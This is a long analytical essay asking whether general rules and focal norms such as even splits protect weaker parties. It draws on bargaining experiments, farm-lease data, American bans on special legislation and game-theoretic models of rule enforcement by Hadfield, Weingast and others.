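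### Taking sides without backing the strong

The psychologists DeScioli and Kurzban (2013), in *A solution to the mysteries of morality*, consider what bystanders should do when two people fight. If half of them join each side, a small quarrel becomes a large one, and bystanders who wanted nothing to do with it get hurt. The bystanders would do better to all choose the same side, whichever it is.

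Suppose a powerful herder and a poor one both claim a goat while ten neighbors watch. If all the neighbors back the powerful herder, they avoid fighting one another. But that herder can then claim a goat from each of them in turn, and the other nine will help every time. If they back their friends and relatives instead, they may split five against five. DeScioli and Kurzban propose that moral judgment evolved to avoid both outcomes. The neighbors condemn an action, such as taking an animal that someone else raised, and side against whoever did it. Their support can shift from one dispute to the next, so nobody gains permanent power over everyone else.

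This gives selfish bystanders a reason to help a weaker party, even if they don't pity the poor herder, as long as each expects the others to take sides based on the action and not on who is stronger. It also helps explain why people making moral judgments attend much more closely to actions than to intended consequences. Witnesses can usually agree that someone struck a blow more easily than they can agree on how much good the person hoped it would do. In *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, DeScioli (2015) argues that earlier evolutionary theories, which treat morality as a means of cooperation, have trouble explaining this focus on actions.

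The protection has gaps, and DeScioli's side of the argument acknowledges some of them. According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Morality*, groups have to invent and debate rules for their most common fights, and people can then use accusations as threats to turn even a victim's family against the victim. Bystanders also favor their friends when they value the friendship more than agreement with the crowd. And a group can define a wrong that only some of its members can commit. If a village condemns "leaving one's master," bystanders will always side against a servant, even if they judge only the action and ignore who did it.

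### Do even splits help the weaker bargainer?

These theories explain why people might converge on an obvious answer. Bargaining experiments, in which people divide money, make it easier to test whether that answer helps the weaker party. An even split is the most obvious division, and it usually gives the weaker party more than its bargaining position would.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. Before bargaining, each person spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers and earned 15 pence per string. These earnings were the person's outside option, the sum they would receive if the pair failed to agree. Without telling either member, the experimenters gave one person in each pair shorter strings, so the outside options usually differed.

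If two people are dividing £10 and would get £4 and £2 without a deal, standard bargaining theory gives each their outside option plus half of the remaining £4, so they get £6 and £4. An even split would give the weaker person £1 more. If the outside options are £6 and £2, the theory predicts £7 and £3. An even split would then give the stronger person £1 less than they would get by walking away.

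In some pairs, each person made one claim at the same time as the other, and both received only their outside options if the claims added up to more than £10. Other pairs had about two minutes to exchange offers. When neither outside option exceeded £5, even splits made up 54 percent of the agreements reached through simultaneous claims and 42 percent of those reached through offers. When one outside option exceeded £5, these figures fell to 5 and 8 percent.

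So the norm protected people who were somewhat weaker but did little for those who were much weaker. The stronger person was willing to split evenly only while an even split left them better off than the alternative. Similarly, Hayek's equal-price rule helps a thirsty settler only while the owner of the spring has customers to lose.

Even where the norm helped the weaker person, it came with more failed deals. Under simultaneous claims, the person with the worse outside option received £4.40 on average in pairs that agreed, about 30 pence more than the theory would give someone with the average outside options. But 38 percent of these pairs failed to agree, compared with 20 percent of those who could exchange offers. If the failed pairs had typical outside options, the weaker person averaged roughly £3.70 across all pairs under simultaneous claims and £4.00 with offers. Exchanging offers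 let the stronger side use more of its advantage, but the weaker side probably still did better because fewer deals failed.

Many people like an even split because it is equal, not only because it is obvious. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review of this research, therefore separates such outcomes from focal points that rest on labels alone, like the name of a meeting place. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of players try to choose the same option from a set in which some labels were more prominent than others. In one version, the labels were Chicago skyscrapers. Players often both chose the prominent option when any match paid them equally. But when one option paid one player even slightly more and the other option favored the partner, the labels had much less effect and many pairs failed to match.

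Raising the stakes doesn't seem to solve this. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger payoffs led more players to choose the prominent option when both players' payoffs were equal. When the payoffs were unequal, raising them made no difference, and players coordinated about as often as theory predicts for people who ignore the labels and choose partly at random. When the inequality is very small, the predicted rate is about half, the same as chance.

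Almost every law favors somebody, so this weakens the case for any rule whose only strength is that it stands out. A legislature choosing between one speed limit for all and a higher one for truckers is like Crawford's unequal players, since truckers prefer the higher limit and everyone else prefers the single one. But the experiments allowed no discussion, and legislators talk constantly. The offers in Aberdeen, a limited form of talk, made agreement more common but less equal.

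### Half the crop in Illinois

People in laboratory experiments bargain for a few pounds with a stranger they will never see again, while farmers negotiate over their living. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, examined a 1995 survey of Illinois farm leases, 935 of which were crop-share contracts. Under these, a tenant works the land and gives the landowner a fixed share of the harvest instead of rent.

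More than 90 percent of the contracts gave the tenant half or two-thirds of the crop, though in principle the share could be any fraction. It ought to vary with the land, because a tenant on poor soil needs a larger share to earn the same living. In the north of the state, where the soil is generally better, 95 percent of tenants received half. In the south, 54 percent received two-thirds, 31 percent received three-fifths and 14 percent received half.

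The regional difference makes economic sense, but the uniformity within each region is harder to justify. The best farms in a county were often nearly twice as productive as the worst, according to an index based on soil, yet neighbors on very different land still used the same share. Southern tenants also tended to receive more than northern tenants on soil of equal quality, although wages were lower in the south. Other contract terms did not make up for the difference, since tenants nearly always supplied the machinery and most contracts divided seed and fertilizer in one of two standard ways.

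Young and Burke concluded in 2001 that the contracts they studied between landowners and tenants were much more uniform than economic conditions would warrant. In their explanation, the two sides renegotiate from time to time and consider the expected return, the appeal of a simple fraction and the custom among their neighbors. In a model built on these motives, terms become nearly uniform within each area and change abruptly at the borders.

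Some of the uniformity may serve a practical purpose, which is to match the tenant's share of the costs to their share of the crop. Of the 757 contracts that gave the tenant half the corn, 717 also had the tenant pay for half the fertilizer. A tenant who pays half the cost and receives half the benefit has good reason to buy the right amount. But matching shares would work just as well at 55 percent, so this incentive can't explain why farmers settled on half.

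The custom shifts income from landowners to tenants, but only to those on good land. If tenants receive half the crop for the same work on any farm, a tenant gets 90 bushels an acre from a field that yields 180, but only 50 from one that yields 100. A companion paper, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts*, confirms that tenants on better land earned considerably more, and so captured part of what would normally go to the landowner as rent.

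Many of these tenants also owned expensive equipment, and some farmed more than a thousand acres leased from several owners, so it is hard to call them a weaker party. But half was also the usual share in West Bengal in the 1970s, where farming was far less mechanized. A share that is common among tenants in such different positions probably doesn't depend very closely on their bargaining power. A desperate tenant may therefore get better terms than they could otherwise negotiate, while a tenant whose prospects improve has trouble getting more.

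How much this protects tenants depends on the share that custom settled on. The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill reported in 1848 that tenants in Italy and France usually kept half, but that on the rich volcanic soil around Naples the landlord took two-thirds. There too, the share did not vary between farms or tenants.

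## Does one rule for everyone stop the strong from writing their own?

In the 1940s, New York City banned advertising on vehicles but let businesses put notices on their own delivery trucks. Railway Express ran about 1,900 trucks in the city and sold space on their sides for other businesses' advertisements. A magistrate's court convicted and fined the company. The company appealed, arguing that an advertisement distracts drivers just as much on the advertiser's own truck as on somebody else's. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Railway Express Agency, Inc. et al. v. New York* (1949). Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately to explain why unequal laws worried him more than harsh ones.

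Jackson saw "no more effective practical guaranty against arbitrary and unreasonable government" than making officials impose on everyone what they would impose on a minority. Officials who can choose a few people to burden avoid angering everyone else. A ban on all vehicle advertising would have hit the city's major newspapers, which used trucks to advertise sensational stories, so the city would have needed much better evidence that the posters caused accidents. Jackson also preferred striking down a rule for unequal treatment because the city can still act if it includes more people. If a court instead rules that government may not restrict the activity at all, nobody can deal with the problem.

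Yet Jackson voted to uphold the exemption. He accepted that nobody had claimed rented posters were more dangerous than the permitted ones, but he thought there was a real difference between advertising one's own business and selling space to others. He cited a long line of highway cases that relied on that difference. Almost any two groups differ in some way, so how much a demand for equal treatment requires depends on which differences a judge accepts.

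In Jackson's argument, officials hold back because they fear the voters. Mahoney and Sanchirico reach a similar conclusion about a regulator who fears nobody and believes every lobbyist.

### The blaster and the bystanders

In Mahoney and Sanchirico's model, each person in a large society carries on one risky activity, such as driving trucks, storing chemicals or blasting rock. Each unit of care prevents harm worth 1, and everyone shares that benefit equally. The person taking care bears its cost, which varies by activity, and care is worth taking when a unit costs less than 1. A regulator decides how much care to require but knows neither the costs nor the benefits. It starts from some existing level and moves it up or down by averaging the requests of those who lobby. Lobbying has a fixed cost, plus a cost that rises with how hard a person pushes.

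Suppose the regulator sets a separate rule for each activity, and care costs the blaster 0.5 per unit. In a society of a thousand people, the blaster saves 0.5 for each unit of care the regulator cuts from the blasting rule, and suffers only a thousandth of the extra harm. Each neighbor also suffers a thousandth, which is too little to justify the fixed cost of lobbying. The regulator therefore hears about each activity only from the person who does it. In the model, each person's lobbying effort equals what they stand to save, so the blasting rule drops by about 0.5 units. If care costs everyone 0.5 per unit, every rule drops by that much. Each unit of care cut saves 0.5 but causes 1 of harm, so the average person ends up 0.25 worse off.

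Now suppose the regulator must set one level of care for all activities. If the blaster gets the requirement cut by one unit, the trucker and everyone else will take one unit less care too. The blaster would save 0.5 but lose 1, so would prefer a stricter rule. Only people whose own care costs more than 1 per unit still want a laxer rule. When many people lobby over the same rule, each has little influence and lobbies only a little, so the rule changes little.

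As the number of activities grows, the average gain per person from having a single rule approaches c(1 − c) − v, where c is the average cost of care and v is the variance, a measure of how widely the costs spread around that average. The variance is subtracted because separate rules have one advantage, which is that the regulator relaxes them most where relaxing them does the most good. This happens because all the lobbyists ask for less care, but those who find care expensive push harder than the rest.

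Two invented societies with the same average cost of 0.5 show how much this matters.

| Costs of care | Variance | Effect of separate rules on the average person | Gain from a single rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 in five activities out of six, 1.0 in the sixth | 0.05 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.2 in ten activities out of thirteen, 1.5 in the other three | 0.30 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

In the second society, three activities in thirteen require care that costs more than it is worth. Separate rules leave the people in those activities 1.75 better off on average, before their lobbying expenses, and leave everyone else 0.46 worse off. Most people there would prefer the single rule, even though people do slightly better on average without it. The single rule hurts a minority with unusual needs, who could otherwise have argued their own case to the regulator.

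Those figures leave out what people spend on lobbying. In the second society, the average person spends at least 0.275 more on lobbying under separate rules than under a single rule, which easily outweighs the 0.05. The formula also leaves out any change that lobbying makes to the single rule. If only a few people found that rule worth lobbying over, they would be those with the most at stake. In both societies they would make it a little stricter, which would benefit the average person.

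The model concerns concentrated interests, like the blaster's, against diffuse ones, like those of a thousand neighbors who each lose a little. It has no unpopular group, and nobody in it is poorer or less skilled than anyone else. A single rule helps the neighbors because the blaster is also one of the trucker's neighbors. A mining company whose owners live abroad could lobby for less care in every activity, because its owners wouldn't breathe the dust.

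Mahoney and Sanchirico concede that a skeptical regulator could discount what lobbyists say and might then set good separate rules. But they doubt that regulators will always do this, since some may enjoy lobbyists' attention. For their argument to work, the regulator must also be bound by the single rule. If the regulator could grant exceptions, the blaster would lobby for one, and so would everyone else. They assume that something like a constitution prevents this.

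### Why would a majority tie its own hands?

In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest*, Buchanan and Congleton propose a constitution that would hold majorities to general rules. They argue that majority rule by its nature leads to unequal treatment, because a winning coalition will favor its own members at other people's expense.

In a hypothetical valley, the farmers upstream outnumber those downstream, and a council decides by majority vote who must work on a shared dam. The numbers are invented and show what each farmer gains.

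| Who must work | Each upstream farmer (majority) | Each downstream farmer (minority) | Allowed if rules must be general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Downstream farmers only | 9 | 1 | No |
| Upstream farmers only | 1 | 9 | No |
| Nobody | 3 | 3 | Yes |

If the council can do as it likes, the upstream farmers gain 9 each by making the downstream farmers do all the work. A generality requirement leaves them a choice between 6 and 3. They choose 6, and the downstream farmers also get 6. The majority is still as selfish, but it can no longer profit by exploiting the minority.

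The result depends on the dam being equally useful to both groups. Suppose it mostly watered the upstream fields, so that when everyone worked, the upstream farmers gained 8 and the downstream farmers gained nothing. The upstream majority would still order everyone to work, under a rule that made no exceptions, and the downstream minority would be worse off than with no dam. A general rule protects people only to the extent that it affects them in similar ways.

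It is also unclear why the upstream farmers would accept the requirement. One of the book's answers, according to the critical essay *On Treating Like Cases Alike*, is that winners can't keep winning. Suppose three farmers divide twelve sacks of grain by majority vote, and two of them vote to take six each. The third can offer one of them seven and keep five. The farmer who now has nothing can then offer six to the one with five, and so on without end. If every new deal wastes some grain, all three would do better to settle permanently on four sacks each.

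This answer assumes that coalitions keep breaking up. A majority united by language or religion might hold together for generations, and its members would have no such reason to give up their advantage. A general rule would then be hardest to get for the minority that needs it most.

A related answer relies on the veil of uncertainty, meaning that people don't know which side of a lasting rule they will later be on. Suppose the farmers choose the valley's constitution before they know who will live where. Without a generality requirement, a family gains 9 if it ends up in the majority and 1 if it ends up in the minority. With the requirement, every family gains 6. A family will prefer the requirement unless it expects to be in the majority more than five-eighths of the time. This holds even if it cares only about itself, and the longer the rules are likely to last, the more reason it has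 to doubt that it will be in the majority that often.

A family that already owns a farm upstream has no such doubt about the next few years, though it may worry about its grandchildren. This uncertainty is greatest for distant and unpredictable matters, and better forecasting would reduce it.

Even people behind a thick veil might want some unequal treatment, as insurance against being poor. In *Generality and redistribution*, a chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Congleton (2010) accept that strict generality can't really apply to payments from one group to another, because some people have to pay more than they receive. A uniform formula can still produce such payments. If everyone pays a fifth of their income in tax and receives $10,000, a household earning $20,000 gains $6,000 and a household earning $80,000 loses $6,000. Whether this is equal treatment depends on whether one judges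 the formula or the result.

### Laws that name nobody

Hayek faced the same difficulty in defining a general law. His ideal law is a "once-and-for-all" command, addressed to unknown people and independent of particular times and places. But he allowed that some laws may apply only to women, to blind people or to people above a certain age. His test for such a law is whether people inside and outside the group both regard the distinction as justified. They don't have to be unanimous, but their opinions shouldn't depend on whether they belong to the group.

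A law admitting guide dogs to restaurants would probably pass the test, since most blind people and most sighted people accept it. A special tax on blind people would fail, and so would the order that only downstream farmers work on the dam. But the test is hard to apply where it matters most, because a group without votes or newspapers has trouble making its opinion known, and the people who wrote the law can say that nobody complained.

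Ronald Hamowy, a student of Hayek's, objected that generality does not limit what a law may command. Hayek had argued that conscription loses much of its coercive character when the state enforces it predictably and impartially. In *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, first published in 1961, Hamowy (1981) describes the same policy as enslaving every male citizen for two years at some time between the ages of 18 and 36. He argues that Hayek's principle would allow a state to take away most basic freedoms as long as it took them from everyone.

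Hamowy also returns to Hayek's example of the spring in the oasis, and supposes that the owner considers the water sacred and won't sell it at any price. This owner would fully meet Hayek's demand for equal treatment while all the settlers died of thirst. In a later paper, *Law and the Liberal Society* (1978), Hamowy concludes that a government under Hayek's rule of law guarantees freedom no better than one with broad discretion.

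That conclusion seems too strong. Legislators who have to send their own sons to war have a reason to hesitate that they wouldn't have if the law took only the sons of immigrants. This was Jackson's point. But Hamowy's example shows how a general law can fall on a particular group. A legislator of sixty can vote to conscript men under 36 without any personal risk, and everyone knows at the time of the vote who will have to serve. Lawmakers can also target a group deliberately, by choosing a general description that fits only its members. Such neutral-looking laws have been used against minorities, and Pennsylvania's legislators used them on cities after the state's voters had forbidden most laws about particular people and places.

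### When American states banned special laws

For much of the nineteenth century, most laws in the United States concerned particular people or places. Historians call these special laws. In its 1831–32 session, Pennsylvania's legislature made John Rutherford's two sons legitimate, dissolved the marriage of Henry and Mary Ann Stille, and gave pensions of $40 a year to three veterans of the Revolution. *States, Not Nation* (Lamoreaux and Wallis 2016) found at most about twenty general laws among the 250 bills enacted that session.

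Many special laws were small favors that did little harm to anyone else, but the same procedure produced bank charters, which legislators kept scarce so that the supporters who received them had little competition. In a Cato Institute summary of their research, Lamoreaux and Wallis describe how politicians out of office denounced these favors as corruption, then handed them out once they won. Winners and losers kept changing places, as Buchanan and Congleton's argument requires, but neither side stopped granting favors, because a politician who stopped risked losing supporters to a rival who continued.

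A financial disaster changed this. In the 1830s, promoters of a canal across Indiana won votes by adding smaller projects for other districts, until the bill became enormous. Indiana borrowed heavily to pay for the projects and defaulted in 1841. Ten years later, the state adopted a constitution that banned special laws on a long list of subjects and required all laws to be "general and of uniform operation throughout the state." Most other states followed by the end of the century.

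The bans greatly changed what legislatures enacted. *Railroads and American Institutional Change* (Mendenhall and Hall, 2025) reports that general laws rose from 8 percent of Indiana's total in 1850 to 65 percent in 1855. Pennsylvania enacted 8,755 special laws and 475 general ones between 1866 and 1872, or about 1,300 laws a year. In 1875, soon after its ban took effect, it enacted 98 laws in all.

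Pennsylvania's old procedures worked much like Mahoney and Sanchirico's separate rules. Once a week, the lower house voted on a long list of special bills without debate. A single objection could remove a bill from the list, but members rarely objected because they had bills of their own to protect. Lamoreaux and Wallis explain in *General Laws and the Emergence of Durable Political Parties* (2025) that even laws that looked general often contained exceptions for whoever had threatened to block them. When Republicans tried to tighten voter registration across the state in 1868, members from Philadelphia held up the bill until it exempted their city and gave local bosses control over who could vote there. Under a ban on special laws, the Philadelphia members would have had to demand the same arrangement for the entire state and persuade a majority to accept it.

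The ban therefore removed, or at least made harder to get, exceptions that had put ordinary voters at the mercy of local bosses. But the people who campaigned for it were powerful. Lamoreaux and Wallis found no popular movement against special laws in Pennsylvania. The demand came from Republican leaders, particularly the Union League of Philadelphia, a club dominated by industrialists and financiers whose businesses had benefited from such laws. Local politicians had been using special laws to build their own followings, and the leaders wanted to bring them into line.

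Rival Republican factions supported the change, and each seems to have expected to benefit. Many hoped to weaken Simon Cameron, a powerful senator who was less enthusiastic about it, but he gained the most. With fewer laws to hand out, politicians relied more on government jobs, and Cameron controlled thousands of federal ones in the state. As the veil of uncertainty would suggest, the factions' ignorance of the future helped produce a general rule, but they acted out of misplaced confidence rather than caution.

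The Democrats, the weaker party in the state, had relied on local favors to make up for the Republicans' control of jobs. Ending those favors for both parties hurt the Democrats because they had no other means of competing. Their share of the state senate fell from nearly half to about a third.

Legislators also looked for ways around the ban. Pennsylvania's supreme court let them divide cities into three classes by size, reasoning that large cities have different needs. Philadelphia was the only city in its class, so a law for that class applied only to Philadelphia. The legislature then created seven classes and wrote a separate rule for cities of the fifth class, apparently with Wilkes-Barre in mind. In 1889 the court struck that law down, calling such classifications "a mere pretext" for local laws. From then on it accepted separate classes only where cities differed so plainly that they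 needed different laws. Apart from these schemes, Lamoreaux and Wallis found little evasion in the statutes of three sample years or in the court's decisions up to 1890. The constitution's wording had left a loophole for disguised special laws, which the judges mostly closed.

Congress was under no such ban, because nobody amended the federal constitution to require general laws. *States, Not Nation* (Lamoreaux and Wallis, 2021) reports that for nearly a century after Indiana's reform, it kept passing special bills that let favored people and companies escape its general laws. Congress made no serious effort to restrain the practice until 1946. As late as 1980, an undercover investigation caught congressmen taking bribes to sponsor a bill granting asylum to a fictitious sheik.

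Mendenhall and Hall offer a less flattering explanation of the state bans. They argue that legislators in a country of small farms profited from selling name changes and divorces, but railroads made it more profitable to write laws for whole industries and collect favors from the companies affected. No legislator could stop doing favors for constituents while others continued, so the legislators needed a constitutional ban to make them all stop together. In Mendenhall and Hall's data, a doubling of a state's railroad mileage is associated with a rise of 2.4 percentage points in its likelihood of adopting a ban. The association is modest, and railroads arrived along with cities, factories and many other changes, so it is weak evidence of legislators' motives. But the theory fits the lack of public demand for the bans and would explain why politicians agreed so readily to give up a source of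 power.

In both accounts, large companies kept plenty of influence after the bans. Businesspeople who had once lobbied for separate charters found a common interest in the wording of general laws, and they organized and spent money together. Mahoney and Sanchirico's model excludes this by assuming that everyone has a different activity and lobbies alone, but twenty railroads that want the same lax rule can share the cost of lobbying for it. Farmers and workers responded by forming associations, and many states began to regulate railroad rates. General laws did less for people who had no part in writing them, including women, who still lacked the vote and many economic rights, and Black Americans, who still faced discrimination when they tried to organize.

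General laws were also hard to pass. A bill's supporters could no longer win over opponents by exempting them, and any benefit they added to attract votes had to apply to the whole state, where it might create as many opponents as supporters. By the mid-1880s, most of Pennsylvania's new general laws covered narrow or uncontroversial matters, such as damage to library books. In 1885 the legislature took up ventilation in the soft-coal mines and appointed a commission to revise the rules, but passed no new law on it that session. Miners had to wait for any improvement, and the delay did no harm to mine owners who were content with the existing rules.

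## Whom does a general rule protect when its subjects must enforce it?

Pennsylvania's judges commanded no troops, so their rulings against disguised special laws mattered only because other people were willing to act on them. Any constitution that requires general rules depends on such enforcers. An enforcer is anyone whose cooperation is needed to punish a breach of the rules, such as customers who stop buying, soldiers who refuse to march or voters who turn out a governor. If enforcers will uphold only rules that serve them, anyone who wants their help has to offer them such rules. That would give even people who care nothing for fairness a reason to make rules general.

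Hadfield and Weingast, a legal scholar and a political scientist, worked out this argument in *What is Law?* (2011) for a market where no court can compel anyone. In every round, two buyers each pay a seller in advance. The seller sometimes gets a chance to deliver something worthless and save the cost of delivering the real goods. A buyer can punish the seller only by staying away for a round.

Suppose the price is 10, delivery costs 5, and the seller values next round's money at 0.9 of today's (the discount factor). Cheating one buyer saves the seller 5. If only that buyer stays away next round, the seller loses a profit of 5, which is worth 4.5 today, so cheating still pays. If both buyers stay away, the lost profit is worth 9 today, and cheating no longer pays.

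With a price of P and a discount factor of δ, it takes both buyers to deter the seller when the cost of delivery is between δP/(1 + δ) and 2δP/(1 + 2δ), or between about 4.7 and 6.4 with these numbers. Below that range one boycotter is enough, and above it even two fail. The last column of the table does the same calculation for a market with three buyers.

| Cost of delivery, which cheating saves | Loss if one buyer boycotts | Loss if two boycott | Loss if three boycott |
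|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. One may consider a delivery two days late a breach of contract, while the other may not mind. Hadfield and Weingast assume that each buyer judges deals by standards that nobody else can fully know. The buyers therefore need an outside body, such as a merchants' guild or a council of village elders, to classify deliveries as wrongful or not. This body cannot punish anyone, and the buyers boycott only if its verdicts give them a reason to.

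Suppose the seller cheats the first buyer. The second buyer has lost nothing and would have to give up a round of useful purchases to join the boycott. But if the second buyer keeps buying, everyone will conclude that this buyer no longer supports the shared rules. The first buyer will then see no point in future boycotts, and the seller can cheat them both. Joining is worth the sacrifice only if the rules protect the second buyer too. If the first buyer proposed rules that covered only their own losses, the second buyer would ignore them, and the rules would not protect either buyer.

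### How much protection does an enforcer get?

But the rules don't have to protect both buyers equally. Suppose the goods are worth 20 to each buyer and the seller has a chance to cheat in one round out of five. Even without enforcement, a buyer gains 6 per round on average, so the second buyer gives up 6 by joining a boycott. If the rules cover a share r of what this buyer regards as cheating, they prevent losses of 4r in every later round, which are worth 36r today. The second buyer should therefore join if the rules cover more than one-sixth of what this buyer regards as cheating.

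The first buyer needs the rules to recognize a larger share of its complaints, because starting the boycott means giving up two rounds of purchases. The rules must recognize about 35 percent of those complaints if the second buyer is certain to join, and about 70 percent if there is only a 50 percent chance of that. Rules that recognized 90 percent of the first buyer's complaints and 20 percent of the second's could win the support of both.

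Hadfield and Weingast suggest why the terms might be more equal than that. Whoever proposes the rules doesn't know what the other buyer cares about, and has a better chance of winning support with rules that use abstract terms and treat both buyers alike. They offer this as a conjecture and don't model how the buyers choose the rules. The argument also depends on the proposer's ignorance, because a proposer who could accurately estimate the other buyer's minimum would have less reason to offer more.

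The rules could also be long and intricate, provided everyone can find out the one answer they give in each case. Two buyers who read them differently might boycott at different times, and each might take the other's mistake for a loss of support. Hadfield and Weingast therefore think a legal order needs some recognized authority to settle doubtful cases, such as a supreme court or medieval Iceland's Law Speaker. Simple rules make misunderstandings less likely, as Schelling's "no gas" did, but an intricate code with a trusted interpreter could too.

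### The elite and the peasant

The protection becomes much narrower when Hadfield and Weingast add a third buyer. They imagine that the first two buyers belong to an elite and the third is a peasant. If two boycotters are still enough to deter the seller, the rules don't need to cover the peasant. A rule could treat a bad delivery as wrongful only when the victim belongs to the elite, and the two elite buyers would enforce it just as willingly. In a footnote to a later article, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Hadfield and Weingast limit the protection to "those who are essential to making enforcement effective."

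When a rule's subjects must enforce it, the people who most need its protection are the least likely to enforce it, because weaker parties by definition lack the means to punish those who break it. This is the most serious limit on the claim that general rules protect weaker parties.

Rules can still cover people who don't help enforce them. The elite buyers might protect the peasant out of kindness or habit, or because "no short measure" is easier to write than a list of the people a seller may cheat. But if the buyers later withdrew that protection, each would save the 6 they give up whenever they boycott on the peasant's behalf, and the peasant could not retaliate. An enforcer who lost protection, by contrast, could stop enforcing, which would hurt the others.

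Changed circumstances can make the elite buyers need a peasant's help with enforcement. Hadfield and Weingast suppose that the seller might be able to sell to only two of the three buyers next round, with every pair equally likely. One of the elite buyers might then be absent and the boycott would depend on the peasant, so the rules would have to cover all three. A greater temptation to cheat would also make the peasant necessary. When delivery costs 7, a boycott by two buyers takes only 5.4 from the seller, which is too little to deter cheating, but a boycott by three takes 8.1. The elite then needs the peasant at least until the cost falls back to 6.

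People who are weak individually can be powerful together. A landlord can replace one tenant who withholds rent but may not survive a strike by the whole village. In large groups, though, each person is tempted to leave the punishing to others. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge this problem. Their model avoids it because the market has only two buyers, and a boycott fails unless both join. They expect that shirking would weaken everyone's confidence in the rules and so do the shirkers some harm too, especially in groups small enough for others to notice. A scattered population of tenants who have never met is probably less protected than its size would lead one to expect.

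Truth on the Market's *What is Law?*, a summary of the original article, describes the model as an existence proof rather than a prediction about real markets. The model proves that self-interested people could sustain general rules without a state. Historical evidence is needed to show how often they do so and how many people they leave out.

### A ruler who needs only one ally

Even people whose help is essential can lose their protection if somebody buys off the others. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) analyzes a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler decides whether to abuse one of the groups. Both groups then decide simultaneously whether to challenge the ruler, which requires some sacrifice. The ruler backs down only if both challenge, and so can survive by robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with the other.

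Suppose a ruler takes 6 from the northerners, gives 2 to the southerners and keeps 4. Each group loses 1 by challenging the ruler. These invented numbers are each group's gains and losses compared with a year in which the ruler leaves everyone alone.

| | Southerners challenge | Southerners stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Northerners challenge | North −1, South −1 | North −7, South +2 |
| Northerners stay quiet | North −6, South +1 | North −6, South +2 |

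The southerners do better by staying quiet, whatever the northerners do. The northerners know this, so they stay quiet too, because a challenge without the southerners would fail and add to their losses. A challenge succeeds only if both groups join it, but this doesn't protect the northerners, because the ruler can use money taken from them to buy the southerners' silence.

The southerners might join a challenge if they could be the next victims. Suppose a joint challenge this year would end the abuse permanently, silence would let it continue every year, and the southerners also have a discount factor of 0.9. Challenging leaves them 3 worse off this year, since they lose 1 instead of gaining 2. With these numbers, challenging is worthwhile if they think their chance of being the victim in each later year is above about 29 percent. A ruler who picks victims unpredictably would therefore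 soon face a challenge from both groups. If the ruler always robs the same religious minority, everyone else has little to fear, so a permanent minority is the easiest target, as it was under majority rule.

Weingast concludes that rights last only where officials find it in their own interest to respect them, and that groups of subjects struggle to coordinate without help because their interests differ. Two such groups need to agree in advance on limits that both will defend, even when the ruler robs only one of them. A constitution can set those limits. But as Hadfield and Weingast describe this work, the constitution has to secure the interests of the groups whose retaliation the ruler fears. It could leave out a third group, too poor to pay or threaten the ruler, without becoming weaker.

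Experiments suggest that people are somewhat kinder than the game assumes, provided they can talk. The economists Cason and Mui (2014), in *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, had participants play leaders and subordinates. Repeated play was far from enough to stop leaders from exploiting subordinates, but letting the subordinates communicate made a critical difference. Communication helped even in a version played only once, where messages would have no effect if people were purely self-interested. In that version, leaders refrained from abuse 7 percent of the time when subordinates couldn't communicate and 25 to 37 percent of the time when they could send messages about whether they intended to resist.

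The freedom to write anything mattered even more. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), a leader could take money from a victim and give some of it to a beneficiary. Victims and beneficiaries successfully resisted together 15 percent of the time when their communication was more restricted and 58 percent of the time when they could write what they liked. So beneficiaries were often willing to challenge a leader who had just paid them. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each individual with a group and found the same rates of abuse and resistance.

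These results offer some hope that people who can enforce a rule will help those who can't. But it is easier to arrange a conversation between groups in a laboratory than between two regions of a country. A ruler who controls the newspapers can keep the groups apart, or persuade each that the other deserves its treatment.

### Does more equal law last longer?

If rules protect only their enforcers, they protect more people as the group of enforcers grows. Gowder (2016), in *The logic of commitment*, argues that this group tends to grow over long periods, because a law with more defenders can survive more kinds of trouble.

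Suppose it takes half of a kingdom's military power to restrain its king. The nobles hold 60 percent, the merchants 15 percent and the king 25 percent, so the nobles can defend a law that protects only nobles. Then the king builds a standing army, and the nobles' share falls to 40 percent, which is too little to defend that law by themselves. If the law also protected merchants, the two groups would still hold 55 percent between them, enough to defend it.

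If a larger group is no harder to organize than a smaller one, a law that serves the larger group can survive every shock that a narrower law could, and some that the narrower law couldn't. Wars, new industries and new ways of governing keep shifting power, so Gowder expects narrow legal orders to collapse more often and general ones to become more common among the survivors. This process resembles natural selection and doesn't require anyone to value equality. But it can go badly at any particular moment. Nobles who have lost their advantage might win over the merchants by offering them legal rights, but if they fail, the king becomes a dictator.

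Gowder adds that legal protection is unusually easy to share. People who are safe from arbitrary police beatings stay just as safe when their neighbors gain the same protection, whereas a city that gives one neighborhood more money has less to give the others. Gowder therefore expects equality before the law to be more common than equality of wealth.

People are also more likely to defend openly equal law than law that merely leaves everyone a little better off than anarchy would. They will take risks to defend a legal system only if they expect others to do the same. Each citizen has some reason to expect this when the law visibly respects everyone's interests, but if it treats a group with contempt, everyone can guess that the group won't defend it.

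Contempt can also turn people against a legal system that still benefits them overall. Gowder reads the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which followed the acquittal of police officers who had beaten Rodney King, as at least partly a response to contempt. It is hard to see what else the rioters stood to gain. If that reading is right, people may demand more from the law than the one-in-six minimum that satisfied the second buyer.

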